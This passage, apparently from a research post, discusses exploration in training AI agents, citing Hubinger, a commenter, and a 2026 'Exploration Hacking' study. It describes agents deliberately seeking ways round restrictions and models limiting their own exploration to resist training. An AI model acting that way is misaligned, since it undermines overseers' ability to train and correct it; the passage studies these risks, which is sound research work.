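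Hubinger's concern matters more when the agent itself decides what to investigate. For example, reducing the randomness of sampling won't stop an agent that deliberately looks for a way round a restriction. An agent can also deliberately explore too little. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models can be made to limit their own exploration and so resist training.

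Aray, a commenter who had worked on Safety Gym, predicted that the boundary between episodes would eventually disappear, along with the distinction between the two kinds of exploration. Hubinger largely agreed, but thought there would still be a difference between exploration that the training objective rewards and exploration that designers have to add. In language-model training, designers add exploration through an entropy bonus. If probing its surroundings helps an agent complete tasks, the training objective rewards that habit, which can persist after training, when the sampling of groups and the entropy bonus have stopped.
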